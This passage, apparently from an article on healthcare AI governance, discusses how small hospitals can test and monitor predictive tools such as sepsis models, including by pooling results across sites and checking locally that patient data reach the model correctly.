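In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) proposes that institutions plan investigations, communication with patients and routes to redress for each tool. Agyei acknowledges that the law doesn't already impose every duty in the proposal.

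### What smaller hospitals can do

Stanford's process needs data scientists, financial analysts and ethicists, whom a small rural hospital is unlikely to employ. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US non-profit, describes a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist sharing responsibility for each model, but says most health systems don't yet have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. ASTP found that 59% of hospitals with fewer than 100 beds used predictive AI, but they were less likely than larger hospitals to report testing their models locally.

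Hussein and colleagues reviewed governance frameworks published between 2019 and 2024 and concluded that many assume extensive resources. They propose a five-level scale, from improvised arrangements to leading practice, so that a hospital can choose a target that fits its resources. The scale may help a hospital plan, but reaching a higher level doesn't prove that its tools are safer.

The easiest way to reduce the work of testing and monitoring is to use fewer tools. A hospital with time to monitor only two should keep the two that address its worst problems and turn the others off. It can also favor tools that similar hospitals have tested independently, and use a ready-made list of measures, such as CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for sepsis models.

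Hospitals with few cases can measure a tool's sensitivity more precisely by pooling their results. A hospital with five sepsis cases a month will have 60 in a year. If it estimates the tool's sensitivity at 60%, the margin of error will be about 12 percentage points. Ten such hospitals together would have 600 cases and a margin of about four points. One analyst, perhaps at a university or a larger hospital, could do the calculations for all of them.

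But pooled results can hide a failure at one site. Each hospital still has to check that its own data reach the model correctly, for example by having a nurse compare ten patients' charts with the inputs the software used. If each comparison takes 15 minutes, a monthly check would take two and a half hours each time. The nurse can also check in the same session that a test alert reaches the right phone.

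A small hospital should be wary of tools whose errors its staff can't see. Doctors have some chance of noticing errors in a drafted visit note because they were at the visit. But when a sepsis model misses a case, staff get no alert, so before relying on such a model, the hospital needs regular access to someone who can look for missed cases.
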